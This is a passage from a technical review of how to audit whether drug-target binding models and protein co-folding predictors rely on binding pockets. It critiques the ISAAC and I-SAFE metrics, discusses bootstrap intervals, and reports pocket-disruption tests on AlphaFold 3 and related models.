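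The overlap rate is the share of control responses that fall inside the middle half of the prior-region responses. It is 0.5 when the two sets of responses have the same distribution, but it can reach 1 for a model that responds only to the pocket. If perturbing the pocket moves the output far up in some cases and far down in others, while the controls don't change it, every control response is zero and falls inside the middle half. A low overlap is also ambiguous, since the control responses may be much larger than the prior-region responses or shifted to one side. In ISAAC's results, the model with the highest separation also had the highest overlap.

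In the example with responses of −0.8, 0.8 and 0.05, the middle half runs from −0.375 to 0.425 with interpolated quartiles. The separation coefficient is then $0.05/0.8 \approx 0.06$, and the overlap rate is 1. Like the Reasoning Score, both values indicate that the pocket hardly matters, but they are not independent evidence, because all three measures are computed from signed responses that cancel.

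### I-SAFE's coherence metrics

In I-SAFE, Tarantino and colleagues look at the outputs for the whole audit set together and ask whether a perturbation moves them in an orderly way. Let $v_i$ be the output for input $i$ before the perturbation and $v'_i$ the output after it, with averages $m$ and $m'$ over $N$ inputs. Write $v_{(i)}$ and $v'_{(i)}$ for the same outputs sorted from lowest to highest. Three quantities are enough to define the metrics:

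$$D^2 = \frac1N\sum_i (v'_i - v_i)^2, \qquad W^2 = \frac1N\sum_i (v'_{(i)} - v_{(i)})^2, \qquad Q^2 = \frac1K\sum_k (q'_k - q_k)^2.$$

$D$ is the typical change in the output of an individual input. $W$, the Wasserstein distance, is the typical change between the two sorted lists, which ignores which input each output belongs to. $Q$ is the typical change in $K$ chosen quantiles, such as the lower quartile, the median and the upper quartile. The metrics are

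$$\text{QBM} = \max\!\left(0,\, 1 - \frac{Q}{D}\right), \qquad \text{WCM} = 1 - \frac{W}{D}, \qquad \text{TI-WCM} = 1 - \frac{\sqrt{W^2 - (m'-m)^2}}{D}.$$

The names stand for Quantile-Based Metric, Wasserstein Coherence Metric and translation-invariant WCM. Low values are supposed to mean a coherent response. For each metric, I-SAFE subtracts the value under the prior-region perturbation from the control value, so a positive contrast means that perturbing the prior region had the more coherent effect.

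WCM is easiest to understand from a small case. Suppose the outputs for three inputs change from (1, 2, 3) to (3, 2, 4). The individual changes are 2, 0 and 1, and their squares add up to 5. The sorted outputs afterwards are (2, 3, 4), each 1 higher than before, and those squares add up to 3. Then

$$\text{WCM} = 1 - \sqrt{3/5} = 0.225.$$

The average has risen from 2 to 3. Subtracting the square of this shift leaves nothing under the root, so TI-WCM is 1. Other changes to the same three outputs give a sense of the scale:

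| Outputs after starting from (1, 2, 3) | What happened | WCM | TI-WCM |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 2, 4) | Shift and partial reordering | 0.225 | 1 |
| (1.001, 2.001, 3.001) | Tiny uniform shift | 0 | 1 |
| (101, 102, 103) | Huge uniform shift | 0 | 1 |
| (2, 4, 6) | Stretching without reordering | 0 | 0.622 |
| (3, 2, 1) | Reversal | 1 | 1 |

WCM is 0 whenever the perturbation preserves the ranking of the inputs by output, and 1 when it only redistributes the same outputs among them. A uniform shift gives 0 whether it is 100 or 0.001, so WCM measures the coherence of the response and not the model's sensitivity. A model that ignores the pocket but scores every input 0.001 higher when the mask is applied gets the best possible WCM. If the outputs do not change, WCM is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero.

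The reverse error is also possible. Imagine a model that has learned binding perfectly and gives scores of 1 and 2 to two pairs that do not bind and 5 to one that does. Masking the pocket should leave the first two scores alone and lower the third, say to 0. This changes the order, and

$$\text{WCM} = 1 - \sqrt{11/25} = 0.337.$$

If the control adds 0.01 to every score, its WCM is 0 and the contrast is −0.337. I-SAFE would then score this model as responding less coherently to the pocket than to the control, even though a plain difference shows that it responds almost only to the pocket. Real audits mix such selective responses with general shifts, so a low WCM should be backed by the size of the response, which reporting $D$ for both perturbations would provide.

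TI-WCM is harder to interpret. According to I-SAFE's appendix, a value of 1 implies that the average output and the ranking of the inputs are both unchanged. In fact, a value of 1 requires the new outputs, as a set, to be a shifted copy of the old ones. The change from (1, 2, 3) to (3, 2, 4) meets this requirement, yet the average rises and the first input overtakes the second. TI-WCM also differs in direction from the other two metrics. A uniform shift is a perfectly orderly response, and WCM scores it 0, but TI-WCM scores it 1, the value that I-SAFE associates with low coherence. A negative TI-WCM contrast may therefore mean only that the prior-region perturbation preserved the shape of the distribution better.

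Used together, WCM and TI-WCM are more informative. The definitions imply that the total squared change $D^2$ splits into three parts:

$$\underbrace{(1-\text{WCM})^2 - (1-\text{TI-WCM})^2}_{\text{common shift}} \;+\; \underbrace{(1-\text{TI-WCM})^2}_{\text{change of shape}} \;+\; \underbrace{1 - (1-\text{WCM})^2}_{\text{reordering}} \;=\; 1.$$

For the change to (3, 2, 4), the shift accounts for 60% and reordering for 40%. For the stretch to (2, 4, 6), the shift accounts for 86% and the change of shape for 14%. Each share has a clear meaning, but the shares still don't measure the size of $D$.

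QBM depends on the choice of quantiles. If five outputs change from (1, 2, 3, 4, 5) to (1, 2, 3, 4, 50), the quartiles stay at 2, 3 and 4, so QBM is 1, its least coherent value. WCM is 0, its most coherent value, because the order of the outputs hasn't changed. The Davis audit set could have the same problem, because a response limited to its few binding pairs would barely move the quartiles. Tarantino and colleagues repeated the calculation with more quantiles, and one model's QBM for the pocket was 0.74 with three quantiles, 0.55 with five and 0.62 with nine.

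### Uncertainty

Every score needs an interval that shows how much it could have varied. The bootstrap is the usual method because it works for any scoring formula. The auditor first decides what unit to draw, which is the difficult step. The auditor then draws a new audit set of the same size from the original, with replacement, and computes the score on it. This is repeated at least 1,000 times, and the interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

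The auditor should analyze the two responses to each input as a pair. Suppose the prior-region mask changes the answer on 30 of 100 images and the control mask changes it on 10, with 8 images changing under both. The difference is 0.20. Its standard error is 0.055 if the two shares are treated as separate samples, but 0.045 if it is computed from the difference for each image. The second is smaller because some images' answers change easily under any mask, and the subtraction removes that variation. Similarly, when comparing two models, the auditor should compute an interval for the difference between their scores on shared inputs, since checking whether two separate intervals overlap ignores the pairing.

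Random perturbations add a second source of variation, because another draw of residues or noise would give other responses. Repeating the draw reduces it, but only up to a point. If responses vary as much between inputs as between draws on one input, an audit of $n$ inputs with $k$ draws each has a variance proportional to

$$\frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{nk}.$$

Increasing the number of noise draws per image from one to ten removes 45% of the variance, and increasing it from ten to a hundred removes only 8% of what is left. Moayeri and colleagues ran 350,000 trials per model, with ten draws at each of seven noise levels, but the trials covered only 5,000 images.

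Inputs that share a patient or a protein are not independent either. Lotfinia and colleagues resample whole patients, so all images of a patient enter or leave the new set together. Gurram resamples cases, each with all its edited versions. As a check, he also resamples patients, or groups of near-identical images where the data do not identify patients. On his main test, which has 507 cases from 416 such groups, this widened the intervals by at most 0.01. On another set it widened them by up to 0.03, and one comparison between models went from $p = 0.037$ to $p = 0.060$, crossing the usual threshold of 0.05.

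The drug-target audits have far more overlap. ISAAC's bootstrap resamples drug-target pairs and their responses, but the 3,044 pairs involve only 208 proteins, or about 15 pairs per protein. If the scores of pairs with the same protein have a correlation of $\rho$, and each protein has $c$ pairs, the variance of the average grows by a factor of roughly

$$1 + (c - 1)\rho.$$

With $c = 15$ and a hypothetical correlation of 0.2, the factor is 3.8, and the intervals should be almost twice as wide. The true correlation could be lower, but it is unlikely to be zero because pairs with the same protein also share its pocket. Each drug also appears with many proteins, so a careful auditor would resample both proteins and drugs.

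Finally, the auditor has to decide whether the claim is about one trained model or an architecture. For one model, the training seed is fixed, so variation between seeds needs no interval. A claim about an architecture needs several training runs, because models that differ only in their seed can rely on different features. ISAAC averages the results of five runs, including their intervals. The averaged interval shows how precise a typical run is, but not how much the runs differ. For the model TAPB, mechanistic dominance averaged 0.535, with a standard deviation of 0.114 across runs. A 95% interval based on those five runs would stretch from about 0.39 to 0.68, so this diagnostic does not show that TAPB models usually respond more to the pocket. ISAAC also changes the training seed and the perturbation seed together. Varying one at a time would show which causes the spread.

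The table lists each score's value when the prior region and the control have the same effect. For the I-SAFE metrics, the listed value refers to the contrast between the control and the prior region.

| Score | Value for equal effects | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSP | 0 | Answers that change more often when the marked region is covered | Changes in confidence that leave the answer the same |
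| ESG | 0 | Denials that follow the removal of the lesion | Whether a low value comes from overlooked lesions, a poor threshold or weak reliance |
| Core accuracy | None | Errors caused by noise outside the core region | Whether noise on the object would do as much harm |
| RFS | 0 | A larger loss of accuracy from foreground noise, relative to the largest possible gap | Differences in region size; unstable when accuracy is near 0 or 1 |
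| Reasoning Score | 0.5 | Larger typical responses in a consistent direction | Strong responses with opposite signs, and the size of all responses |
| Separation coefficient | 0 | A distance between the typical responses to the two regions | Which region had the larger effect |
| Overlap rate | 0.5 | Control responses that fall outside the usual range for the prior region | Whether those responses are larger or only different |
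| QBM | 0 | Movement of the chosen quantiles, relative to individual changes | Responses limited to a few inputs |
| WCM | 0 | Whether the inputs keep their order | The size of the response; penalises a correct response limited to some inputs |
| TI-WCM | 0 | Changes in the shape of the output distribution | Uniform shifts, and reordering that leaves the shape intact |

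## A complete audit of three drug-target models

ISAAC and I-SAFE test the same three models on the same data, so together they amount to one audit scored in two ways.

### The task and its known shortcuts

The models predict whether a given drug binds a given protein. *Recent Advances in Deep Learning-Based Drug-Target Binding Affinity Prediction* (2026) defines binding affinity as how strongly a drug interacts with its target, usually at a specific region called the binding site. The Davis data contain 31,824 affinity measurements, all from one assay panel, according to *Towards Precision Protein-Ligand Affinity Prediction Benchmark*. Each is a dissociation constant $K_d$, the concentration at which the drug occupies half of the protein molecules, so a low value means strong binding. Researchers usually convert it to $pK_d = -\log_{10} K_d$, which is higher for stronger binding.

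About 70% of Davis pairs have the floor value of 5, which means the assay found very weak binding or none. ISAAC and I-SAFE use a yes-or-no label instead, and only 5.1% of their audited pairs count as binders. Since about 30% of Davis pairs have measurable affinity, the cut-off for a binder must be well above the lowest measurable affinity. If the audited pairs resemble the rest, about a quarter of those labelled non-binders have measurable affinity.

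A model can do well on such data without learning how drugs fit into pockets. Sun and Wang gave trained models nonsense pairs, such as a protein paired with itself, and assumed that the correct prediction was no interaction. Many of the predicted probabilities of interaction were high. The probabilities also correlated with the share of positive labels that the same drug or protein had in training, with coefficients from 0.38 to 0.63 across four models of drug-target or drug-drug interaction.

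Sun and Wang also describe an older test called label reversal. If drug $i$ binds protein $m$ but not $n$, the test set includes another drug $j$ that binds $n$ but not $m$. A model that only adds a drug term and a protein term, $a(d) + b(t)$, cannot rank the two proteins correctly for both drugs, because the correct ranking for $i$ requires $b(m) > b(n)$ and the correct ranking for $j$ requires $b(n) > b(m)$.

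To find the cause of the shortcut, Lin and colleagues took two trained models and replaced the internal features of either the drug or the protein with random numbers. On the BindingDB dataset, pairs with positive labels still clustered together when only the protein features were real, but were almost randomly mixed when only the drug features were real. They then built two new training sets. When the drugs had uneven labels and the proteins had balanced ones, the clustering appeared for drugs instead. When both had balanced labels, it disappeared. This is good evidence that uneven labels cause the shortcut. Most of these tests used datasets other than Davis, but Lin and colleagues report the same bias towards proteins there.

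### How the three models read a protein

In *DeepDTA*, Öztürk, Ozkirimli and Özgür (2018) represent each amino acid by 128 numbers and pass the sequence through three convolutional layers. They tried windows of 4, 8 and 12 residues. With a window of width $w$ in every layer, each value in the last layer depends on $3w - 2$ neighbouring residues, or 22 for a window of 8. The model keeps the strongest responses and combines them with features computed in the same way from the drug's chemical formula, written as text.

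For the Davis data, Öztürk and colleagues cut off every protein after 1,200 residues, although the longest has 2,549. If the audited version does the same, disturbing a residue beyond that point cannot change the model's output. This would weaken the control response for many long proteins, and the pocket response for any protein whose pocket lies beyond the cutoff.

DeepConvDTI (Lee, Keum and Nam, 2019) slides filters of several widths along up to 2,500 residues of a protein and keeps only each filter's highest value. Changing a residue can therefore affect the prediction only if the residue lies in a window that produced one of these values, or if the change gives another window a higher value.

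Lee and colleagues tested whether the winning windows covered known binding sites more often than random windows would. Of the 7,179 protein structures they tested, 14.6% gave a significant result at the 1% level and 42.2% at the 10% level. Both rates are higher than chance would produce, and they concluded that the model can detect binding sites, but most structures gave no significant result even at the 10% level.

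Both convolutional models compute the same protein features for every drug and combine them with the drug's features only in the final layers. TAPB uses attention to weight the residues differently depending on the drug. It also starts from features computed by ESM-2, a language model pre-trained on protein sequences. Each residue's ESM-2 features reflect the residues around it.

Lin and colleagues designed TAPB to make memorising proteins harder. During training, they delete a random 70% of the residue features and replace each remaining one, with a probability of 20%, by the average feature of a random amino acid. They also sort the training proteins into clusters $c_i$ and average the prediction over all of them:

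$$P(Y \mid D, do(T)) = \sum_i P(Y \mid D, T, c_i)\,P(c_i).$$

Here $Y$ is the label, $D$ the drug, $T$ the protein and $P(c_i)$ the share of training proteins in cluster $i$. The notation $do(T)$, from causal inference, means setting the protein by intervention. Because the weights $P(c_i)$ are the same for every protein, the model should be less able to use a protein's type to predict the label. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the attention remains noisy and that only a few of its components locate the true binding sites.

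### The audited pairs

The models use a random split of the Davis pairs, with 70% for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing. The audit set is the part of the test data with usable pocket annotations. It contains 3,044 pairs, including 154 binders, and covers 208 kinases.

Tarantino and colleagues hold the drug fixed, so any change in the output comes from the protein. They record the raw score before any threshold, and the audit does not use the labels. For the main results, they combine masking and same-class substitution and average over five training runs of each model.

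### Results

The ISAAC results, with 95% intervals in brackets, are:

| Measure | DeepConvDTI | DeepDTA | TAPB |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.876 (0.874 to 0.879) | 0.907 (0.900 to 0.917) | 0.882 (0.833 to 0.909) |
| Reasoning Score (neutral: 0.5) | 0.414 (0.406 to 0.421) | 0.441 (0.432 to 0.450) | 0.521 (0.512 to 0.530) |
| Separation coefficient | 0.061 (0.028 to 0.100) | 0.079 (0.037 to 0.122) | 0.458 (0.417 to 0.497) |
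| Overlap rate | 0.347 (0.329 to 0.366) | 0.379 (0.358 to 0.402) | 0.417 (0.394 to 0.444) |

A Reasoning Score of 0.414 means the typical control response is about 1.4 times the pocket response. At 0.521, the pocket response is about 1.1 times the control response. The two convolutional models therefore respond more to the controls, and TAPB responds slightly more to the pocket.

The convolutional models' low separation means their typical pocket and control responses are nearly equal. Their overlap rates are still well below 0.5, so the control responses must be more widely spread.

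The directional measures, given as the average and standard deviation over the five runs, point the same way:

| Measure | DeepConvDTI | DeepDTA | TAPB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign consistency | 0.524 ± 0.012 | 0.554 ± 0.015 | 0.741 ± 0.050 |
| Mechanistic-to-spurious ratio (neutral: 1) | 0.665 ± 0.069 | 0.754 ± 0.058 | 1.245 ± 0.323 |
| Mechanistic dominance (neutral: 0.5) | 0.328 ± 0.046 | 0.398 ± 0.027 | 0.535 ± 0.114 |

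If the five runs are treated as a sample, the 95% intervals for the ratio are 0.58 to 0.75 for DeepConvDTI, 0.68 to 0.83 for DeepDTA and 0.84 to 1.65 for TAPB. The ratios for the two convolutional models are clearly below 1, even though this measure tends to be too high. TAPB's ratio is not clearly above 1, since its interval includes 1.

In I-SAFE, Tarantino and colleagues report the following contrasts, where a positive value means that disturbing the pocket had the more coherent effect:

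| Contrast | DeepConvDTI | DeepDTA | TAPB |
|---|---|---|---|
| QBM | −0.011 (−0.090 to 0.068) | −0.021 (−0.099 to 0.057) | +0.093 (0.039 to 0.147) |
| WCM | −0.046 (−0.081 to −0.012) | −0.013 (−0.057 to 0.031) | +0.063 (0.028 to 0.099) |
| TI-WCM | −0.043 (−0.078 to −0.009) | −0.014 (−0.054 to 0.026) | −0.038 (−0.082 to 0.006) |

Only TAPB has clearly positive contrasts, on QBM and WCM. Its QBM contrast stays positive with more quantiles, at about 0.05 with five and 0.07 with nine. Tarantino and colleagues conclude that both the general level and the ranking of TAPB's outputs respond selectively to the binding pocket. In ISAAC, they suggest that TAPB's attention mechanism causes this selectivity.

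The published WCM and TI-WCM values also give the shares of common shift, change of shape and reordering in each model's total squared change. The shares are approximate because the published values are themselves averages:

| Model and region | Common shift | Change of shape | Reordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepConvDTI, pocket | 1% | 23% | 76% |
| DeepConvDTI, control | 1% | 27% | 71% |
| DeepDTA, pocket | 2% | 4% | 95% |
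| DeepDTA, control | 2% | 4% | 94% |
| TAPB, pocket | 26% | 5% | 69% |
| TAPB, control | 18% | 6% | 76% |

TAPB's positive result on WCM comes from the first column. Disturbing the pocket shifts its scores together, up or down, more than disturbing the control does. Whether a model that has learned how binding works should do this depends on the non-binders.

### Masking and substitution disagree about TAPB

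The overall Reasoning Score combines two operators that give different answers for TAPB:

| Model | Masking | Same-class substitution |
|---|---|---|
| DeepConvDTI | 0.402 (0.394 to 0.410) | 0.427 (0.419 to 0.433) |
| DeepDTA | 0.427 (0.419 to 0.436) | 0.448 (0.439 to 0.456) |
| TAPB | 0.440 (0.430 to 0.449) | 0.586 (0.577 to 0.595) |

The models rank in the same order under both perturbations, as Tarantino and colleagues emphasise, but TAPB's lead over DeepDTA is 0.138 under substitution and only 0.013 under masking, where their intervals overlap. More importantly, TAPB favours the pocket only under substitution. Its score under masking is below 0.5, so by this measure it responds more to the controls than to the pocket.

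This is surprising at first, because masking removes more information than replacing a residue with a chemically similar one. TAPB's training may explain it. Lin and colleagues computed the ESM-2 features once, from intact sequences, and deleted or replaced features afterwards, so the rest of TAPB was never trained on the features that ESM-2 produces for a sequence full of X's. Masking any region could therefore cause a large artefact that hides a preference for the pocket. Substitution yields a sequence more like a natural protein, so its artefact is probably smaller.

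The misleading result may instead come from substitution, and a third operator would help to decide. I-SAFE pools the two operators, so its positive contrasts for TAPB may depend on substitution. Reporting the results for each operator separately would be an easy addition.

### How comparable the accuracies are

Tarantino and colleagues judge the three models to be comparably accurate because their AUROCs differ by about 0.03. But DeepConvDTI ranks a random binder below a random non-binder 12.4% of the time, compared with 9.3% for DeepDTA, so DeepDTA makes a quarter fewer of these errors. The reported intervals for these two models do not overlap.

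However, the reported intervals are too narrow to capture the uncertainty in how well the models would do on new pairs. With only 154 binders, a standard approximation puts the uncertainty of an AUROC of 0.876 at about ±0.036, but the reported interval is about ±0.003. The reported intervals probably reflect differences between training runs more than the uncertainty from having so few binders. Comparing DeepDTA with another model on resampled sets of the same pairs would show whether its lead is likely to persist on new pairs.

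TAPB has the highest Reasoning Score, although DeepDTA is the most accurate model. This counts against the explanation that more accurate models simply rely more on the pocket, in which case the audit would add little to the AUROC. But TAPB's accuracy and mechanistic dominance both vary a good deal between runs. Plotting the two against each other for each run would show whether its more accurate runs also respond most to the pocket.

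### What should happen to the score of a non-binder

With so few binders, the audit scores mostly describe how the models respond to pairs that do not bind. Suppose a model responded only to the pocket for every binder, giving a Reasoning Score of 1, and equally to both regions for every non-binder, giving 0.5. Its overall score would be

$$0.051 \times 1 + 0.949 \times 0.5 = 0.525.$$

TAPB scores 0.586 under substitution, so non-binders must account for part of that score. They must also account for part of the overall gap of 0.080 between TAPB and DeepDTA, because binders would contribute only 0.051 to the gap even if one model scored 1 on every binder and the other scored 0.

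For a non-binder, the correct response to a perturbation depends on the operator. Substitution produces a slightly different protein, which the drug usually won't bind either, so the score should stay low. Masking removes information about the pocket, so the score should move towards the one that matches the general rate of binding. On a log-odds scale, that is about −2.9 for a binding rate of 5%. If the model had used the pocket to rule out binding, with a score of −6 (a probability of about 0.2%), masking the pocket should therefore raise the score. For a binder with a score of 3, masking should lower it towards the same −2.9.

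A change in the prediction for a non-binder under masking can thus be real evidence of reliance, provided that it is in the right direction. But if a model only recognised kinases by their pockets, masking would move predictions for binders and non-binders the same way. TAPB's common shift does not distinguish these explanations, because a shift across the audit set is mostly a shift of non-binders. Reporting signed responses separately for binders and non-binders would distinguish them.

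Using raw scores is also a problem because a change from −6 to −8 counts as much as one from 0 to −2. The first lowers the probability by about 0.2 percentage points, while the second lowers it from 50% to 12%. Many of the responses in the audit could be changes of the first kind.

The interval for TAPB's Reasoning Score is about ±0.009 with 3,044 pairs. Auditing only the 154 binders would widen it to about ±0.04, if binders vary as much as other pairs do. That might be precise enough to detect a gap of 0.08 between TAPB and DeepDTA, but not the gap of 0.027 between DeepDTA and DeepConvDTI. Training the models on five different splits, so that every pair is in the test set once, would raise the number of binders to about 770 and narrow the interval to about ±0.02.

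A small response is sometimes correct even for binders. In *Towards Precision Protein-Ligand Affinity Prediction Benchmark*, the median change in $pK_d$ between a normal kinase and a modified one was only −0.04, although individual changes ranged from −4.49 to 3.02. Because the yes-or-no label hides weak binders, an auditor could use the original measurements to divide the pairs into strong binders, weaker but measurable binders, and pairs at the floor, then check whether the pocket response falls from one group to the next.

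Some of this may not require new model runs. Along with I-SAFE, Tarantino and colleagues supply the audit outputs from each run, and recomputing all the I-SAFE results from these outputs takes about 17 minutes on a laptop.

### The same proteins in training and test

Lin and colleagues acknowledge that proteins overlap heavily between the training and test data of their random splits, as expected from the number of test kinases. In the usual version of the Davis data, with 68 drugs, each kinase has about 48 pairs available for training and 14 for testing, which is consistent with the average of about 15 audited pairs per kinase.

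The test set contains 379 distinct proteins, which is probably nearly every one in Davis. Of the 442 kinase entries in Davis, 56 are modified versions of other entries, and a few more are separate domains of one protein. That leaves about 380 distinct proteins.

The reported accuracies therefore measure performance on new combinations of drugs and proteins that were already in the training data. Sun and Wang found that accuracy on BindingDB fell by a large margin when either the drug or the protein was new, and fell most when both were.

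Memorisation of proteins could also help explain why the two convolutional models score below 0.5. Kinase pockets resemble one another, while other parts of the sequence vary more, which makes them more useful for telling kinases apart. A model that identifies each protein and reproduces its binding record might therefore respond more strongly outside the pocket. TAPB has the highest score and also the training method designed to prevent memorisation, which fits this explanation. The scattered shape of the controls is another possible cause, and the published results do not distinguish between these explanations.

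A useful baseline would be a model with only a drug term and a protein term, fitted to the training pairs and tested on the same 3,044 pairs. If its AUROC came close to 0.88, the audited models' accuracy would be little evidence that they had learned how drugs fit pockets. An audit on unfamiliar kinases would require retraining all three models without those kinases and their close relatives.

### What rests on one dataset and one prior

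I-SAFE is not an independent replication of ISAAC, because the two papers share two authors, the three models, the Davis data, the KLIFS pockets and both operators. Their agreement shows that TAPB stands out under two kinds of score, but not how the models would behave on other data.

The papers' best-supported joint finding is that the convolutional models trained on Davis, DeepConvDTI and DeepDTA, do not respond more to the pocket than to scattered residues elsewhere. This holds under both operators, and none of the I-SAFE contrasts is positive for either model. The papers also show that AUROC does not predict the audit result, since the model with the highest AUROC responds more to the controls than to the pocket. The evidence that TAPB responds more to the pocket is weaker, because the result depends on the operator and varies between runs.

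The explanation for TAPB's result is even weaker, because TAPB differs from the other models in more than its attention mechanism. It also uses ESM-2 features, randomly deletes residues and averages over clusters. Lin and colleagues trained seven versions of TAPB with different combinations of components, and auditing these would show which component changes the response to the pocket.

Tarantino and colleagues acknowledge that they tested three sequence-based models on one dataset and perturbed only the protein. They suggest testing on KIBA next. Its proteins are also kinases, so the KLIFS pockets could still serve as the prior. Öztürk and colleagues list 2,111 drugs for KIBA, compared with 68 for Davis, so it would be a much better test of whether the response to a pocket depends on the drug. KLIFS covers only kinases, so extending the conclusions to other proteins would require a different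 source of binding sites.

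## Audits where physics predicts the outcome: altered binding sites in structure predictors

In the drug-target audit, the right response to a disturbed pocket was often unclear because most of the pairs did not bind. Structure predictors allow a stronger test. The auditor starts with a protein and a molecule that bind in experiments, changes the binding site so that the molecule no longer fits, and checks where the model places the molecule. Physics determines which way the prediction should move, so an unchanged prediction is a warning sign.

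### How co-folding models work

A co-folding model predicts the three-dimensional structure of a protein and a molecule bound to it, called the ligand. It takes as input the protein's sequence and the ligand's chemical structure. Most of these models also use an alignment, a table of the sequences of related proteins. They learn from the Protein Data Bank (PDB), the public archive of experimentally determined structures. To generate a structure, they start from random coordinates for all the atoms and move them step by step towards a plausible arrangement (Hasyim, 2026, *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?*). A different random start can give a different structure.

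To score the ligand's position, or pose, researchers align the predicted protein with the experimental one and compute the root-mean-square deviation

$$\text{RMSD} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert r_i - r_i^{*}\rVert^2},$$

where $r_i$ is the predicted position of ligand atom $i$, $r_i^{*}$ its experimental position and $n$ the number of atoms. A pose usually counts as correct if the RMSD is below 2 Å, slightly more than the length of a bond between two carbon atoms.

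### Three ways to ruin a pocket

*Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* (Masters, Mahmoud and Lill, 2025) tested four models released in 2024: AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1. Its main example is the kinase CDK2 with ATP. The prior region is the 11 residues whose side chains come within 3.5 Å of ATP in the crystal structure, far fewer than the 85 KLIFS positions.

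They changed all 11 residues at once, in three ways. Replacing them with glycine, which has almost no side chain, removes the contacts and leaves an empty space. Replacing them with phenylalanine fills the space with bulky, water-repelling rings. In the third version, each residue becomes one with very different properties, according to the Miyata distance

$$d = \sqrt{z_p^2 + z_v^2}.$$

Here $z_p$ is the difference in polarity between the old and new amino acids, and $z_v$ is the difference in volume, both in standard deviations. For example, small alanine becomes bulky tryptophan.

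To find out what should happen, Masters and colleagues simulated the atoms' motion with a technique that pushes the ligand in and out of the pocket and estimates how likely it is to be bound.

| Pocket residues | Simulated probability that ATP is bound | Where the models put ATP |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.61 | In the pocket, with an RMSD from 0.2 Å (AlphaFold 3) to 2.2 Å (RoseTTAFold All-Atom) |
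| All glycine | 0.42 | In the pocket, in much the same pose, for all four |
| All phenylalanine | 0.00 | Entirely in the pocket for RoseTTAFold All-Atom and Chai-1, shifted but still nearby for the other two |
| All dissimilar | 0.00 | In the original pocket for all four |

The last two rows contain clear errors. A pocket full of phenylalanine has no room for ATP, and several of the predicted structures have overlapping atoms. The glycine test is much weaker because, in the simulation, the odds that ATP is bound fell only by a factor of about two, far less than the effect of the single mutation T790M on lapatinib. Masters and colleagues explain that ATP keeps several contacts with the protein's backbone, which remain when side chains are replaced. An unchanged pose in the glycine pocket may therefore be correct.

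The new residues had some effect on the predictions. In the third version, Boltz-1 and Chai-1 stacked ATP's flat ring system against one of the new tryptophans. This type of contact is chemically sensible, but it was in the wrong place.

The expected outcome comes only from simulation and chemical reasoning. In the published *Peer Review File*, Masters and colleagues concede that they have no laboratory evidence that the altered proteins fail to bind. They also report two faster physics-based checks, neither of which was reliable. In the phenylalanine pocket, a quick energy calculation showed ATP binding more tightly than in the original pocket (−236 against −194 kJ/mol), and the docking program Smina placed ATP near its original position. The docking result is less surprising because Smina used protein structures that a co-folding model had predicted with ATP present. Both checks did detect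 the disruption in the pocket of dissimilar residues.

### From one kinase to 285 complexes

Because CDK2 with ATP was in the models' training data, Masters and colleagues repeated the test on the kinase MEK1 with an inhibitor, a complex that none of the four models had trained on. AlphaFold 3, Chai-1 and Boltz-1 placed the inhibitor nearly correctly and kept it there after all three changes. RoseTTAFold All-Atom misplaced it even in the intact pocket, so its response to the changes means little. The result rules out simple recall of this one structure, but the PDB contains many other kinases with inhibitors in the same site.

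At a reviewer's request, they also applied the three changes to CASF-2016, a standard set of 285 protein-ligand complexes, testing only AlphaFold 3. After each change, more than half of the poses it had predicted correctly stayed within 2 Å of the original. Among complexes with a confidence score above 80, 78% had a correct pose with the pocket intact, and 42% to 52% still had the same pose after disruption. If these percentages cover the same complexes, 54% to 67% of the correct poses stayed the same.

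These complexes were all in the training data, according to the replies to the reviewers, so the figures could be lower for complexes outside it. However, Masters and colleagues found no relation between the number of training examples and how easily a pose moved, and no protein family had clearly better results than the rest.

### Changing the ligand

The auditor can also alter the ligand instead of the protein. Masters and colleagues took glucose bound to the enzyme glucose dehydrogenase and added methyl groups one at a time, which makes the glucose bulkier and removes the hydrogen bonds that hold it. In the simulation, the probability of binding fell from 0.91 for ordinary glucose to 0.81 with one methyl group, 0.06 with two and zero with three or more.

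AlphaFold 3 and RoseTTAFold All-Atom moved the sugar out gradually, though it stayed close to the pocket. Boltz-1 responded most slowly. Chai-1 expelled the sugar after the first methyl group. Masters and colleagues describe this as the expected response, but their own simulation suggests that glucose with one methyl group should usually stay bound. Predicting only the direction of the change is not enough to judge such a case, because a model can also respond too strongly.

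For ATP, researchers replaced the negatively charged phosphates with positively charged groups, which the positively charged pocket should repel. The first replacement had little effect on any model. With three positive charges, AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 moved the ligand partly out, while the other two hardly moved it. The simulated probability of binding was zero for all three charges, but the calculation counted the ligand as bound only if the whole molecule, including the charged groups, stayed within 2 Å of the original pose. A ligand would therefore count as unbound even if only its tail swung out, so the partial shifts in AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 may be more accurate than the zeros suggest.

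### Disruptive mutations across whole proteins

In *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026) asked a similar question about the fold of the protein itself. They took 200 proteins whose structures appeared after AlphaFold 3's training cutoff, half single chains and half multi-chain complexes. They replaced 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% or 70% of the residues with the most disruptive substitutes available. They mostly changed residues near the middle of the sequence, which are more likely to lie in the protein's core. Choosing buried residues directly gave nearly the same results.

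They used the TM-score to compare each model's prediction for a mutated protein with its prediction for the intact one. The score runs from 0 to 1, and values above 0.5 usually mean that two structures share the same fold. Used this way, it measures how much the mutation changed the prediction, not how accurate the prediction was.

With 40% of residues replaced, AlphaFold 3 still predicted the same fold for single chains on average, and for more than 40% of the complexes. Contacts between chains were more sensitive, and about half had changed beyond the usual threshold when 20% of residues were replaced. With 70% replaced, the folds collapsed as well. The results were no different for proteins with relatives in the training data than for those without.

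AlphaFold 3's confidence declined slowly as more residues were replaced. Its average ranking score was 0.73 with 5% of residues replaced and 0.62 with 20%, and it dropped below 0.6, a common threshold for high confidence, only at 40%. Deleting residues lowered the score faster, from 0.76 with 1% deleted to 0.48 with 10%, but even with 10% deleted, the great majority of single chains kept their predicted fold.

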